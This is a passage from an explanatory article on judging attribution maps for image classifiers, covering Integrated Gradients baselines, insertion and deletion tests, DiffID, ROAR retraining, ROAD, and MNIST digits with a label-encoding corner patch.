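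Circularity aside, the class score can drop either because the network has lost information it needs or because the altered image is unlike any in its training data. An ordinary classifier has not learned to handle a photograph with thousands of scattered grey pixels. Sara Hooker and colleagues raised this objection in 2019.

Sturmfels and colleagues reply that IG has the same problem, because it computes gradients on mixtures of a baseline and a photograph, which are also unfamiliar to the network. This gives anyone who rejects removal tests on these grounds a reason to doubt IG too, but it doesn't make the tests more reliable. If a network wrongly treats black patches as evidence for some class, IG from a black baseline and a test that blackens pixels may both reflect that error, so their agreement would prove little.

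Picard and colleagues measured how far each altered image was from the training data by comparing the network's internal features for that image with those of its nearest neighbour in a reference set. They found that 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, and 80% of the deletion score came from images close to it. Filling the removed areas with a generative model did not eliminate the trade-off between erasing information and keeping the images close to the training data.

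Across 11 replacements and 14,000 maps, insertion ranked attribution methods much more consistently than deletion did. Picard and colleagues attribute this consistency to insertion's unfamiliar starting image. Methods that quickly restore a recognisable photograph score well whatever the replacement, so a stable ranking does not show that the test measures faithfulness.

DiffID subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to cancel the effect of unfamiliar images. This works if the effect is equal in both. But if unfamiliarity lowers the insertion area by 0.10 and the deletion area by 0.02, DiffID falls by 0.08. Measurements by Picard and colleagues suggest that the effects are unequal, because insertion relies much more on unfamiliar images.

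For a linear model, DiffID ranks maps in the same order as the insertion or deletion test alone, provided both tests use the same replacement image. The insertion and deletion outputs at each step then add up to f(x) + f(r), whichever pixels the map selects, so a map with a larger insertion area must have a smaller deletion area.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed Remove and Retrain (ROAR), which deletes the highest-scoring pixels from both the training and test images, then trains a new network on the altered training images. The altered test images are therefore similar to those the network was trained on, and it can learn to ignore the replacement colour. If its accuracy is still low, the deleted pixels probably held information that the remaining pixels do not.

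Retraining takes a lot of computation. Comparing four baselines at five removal levels requires training 20 new networks, before any repeats or controls. It also requires an attribution map for every training image. ImageNet has 1.28 million of these, so IG with 500 steps needs 640 million gradients per baseline.

The test also measures the new network instead of the original one. Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of two inputs that carry nearly the same information. The original network uses only the first, and an attribution method correctly gives that input all the credit. After the test deletes it, the new network can learn to use the second input and lose almost no accuracy. The attribution would then look wrong even though it described the original network correctly. Neighbouring pixels are often this similar, so the problem is likely to arise in photographs.

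The pattern of deleted pixels can also reveal an image's class. If a map traces a goldfinch precisely, deleting the pixels it ranks highest leaves a grey patch in the shape of a goldfinch. A retrained network could learn to recognise that shape, and its accuracy would stay high because the map was precise. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* therefore also uses ROAD, a test that fills in deleted pixels so that their outline is harder to detect.

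In the paper's retraining test on CIFAR-10, deleting half of the pixels according to Spectral IG reduced accuracy to about 30%, the lowest of any method. Spectral IG also had the best overall ROAD score on all three ImageNet networks. Both tests compared attribution methods in their standard settings, so they do not show which of the four baselines is best for ordinary IG.

### Digits with the answer in the corner

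Because removal tests are hard to interpret, it is tempting to choose the baseline whose map best matches the visible object. The altered MNIST digits from the previous section, whose top left corner gives away the answer, show why this is unsafe. For the digit y, the corner has this brightness:

corner brightness = 255 × y/9

The corner is black for a 0, white for a 9 and an intermediate grey for the digits in between. Sturmfels and colleagues removed the patch from the test images and confirmed that their network relied heavily on it, so a map that traces the digit is wrong for this network.

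The formula also shows how a deletion test can miss an error caused by a black baseline. In an image of a 0, the corner is already black, so a black baseline gives it a score of zero. But the corner matters, because making it white would turn it into the code for a 9, and the network would probably change its answer. A test that replaces pixels with black can't detect the error, because the corner stays the same.

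For the other digits, black doesn't represent missing information either. Blackening the corner of a 7 replaces the code for 7 with the code for 0, which gives the network false information. The score for "7" should still fall sharply, correctly showing that the corner matters.

The corner test is easier to interpret than most removal tests because Sturmfels and colleagues put the code in the corner themselves and so knew which patch to remove. In an ordinary photograph, nobody knows in advance which pixels the network uses.

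They also altered MNIST by scattering noise across each image and encoding the digit in the noise's intensity. The maps for a trained network with more than 99% accuracy and an untrained one looked the same. The trained network's scattered map could still be correct, because pixels all over the image carried information about the digit. Such similarity usually suggests that a method's maps don't depend on what the network has learned.
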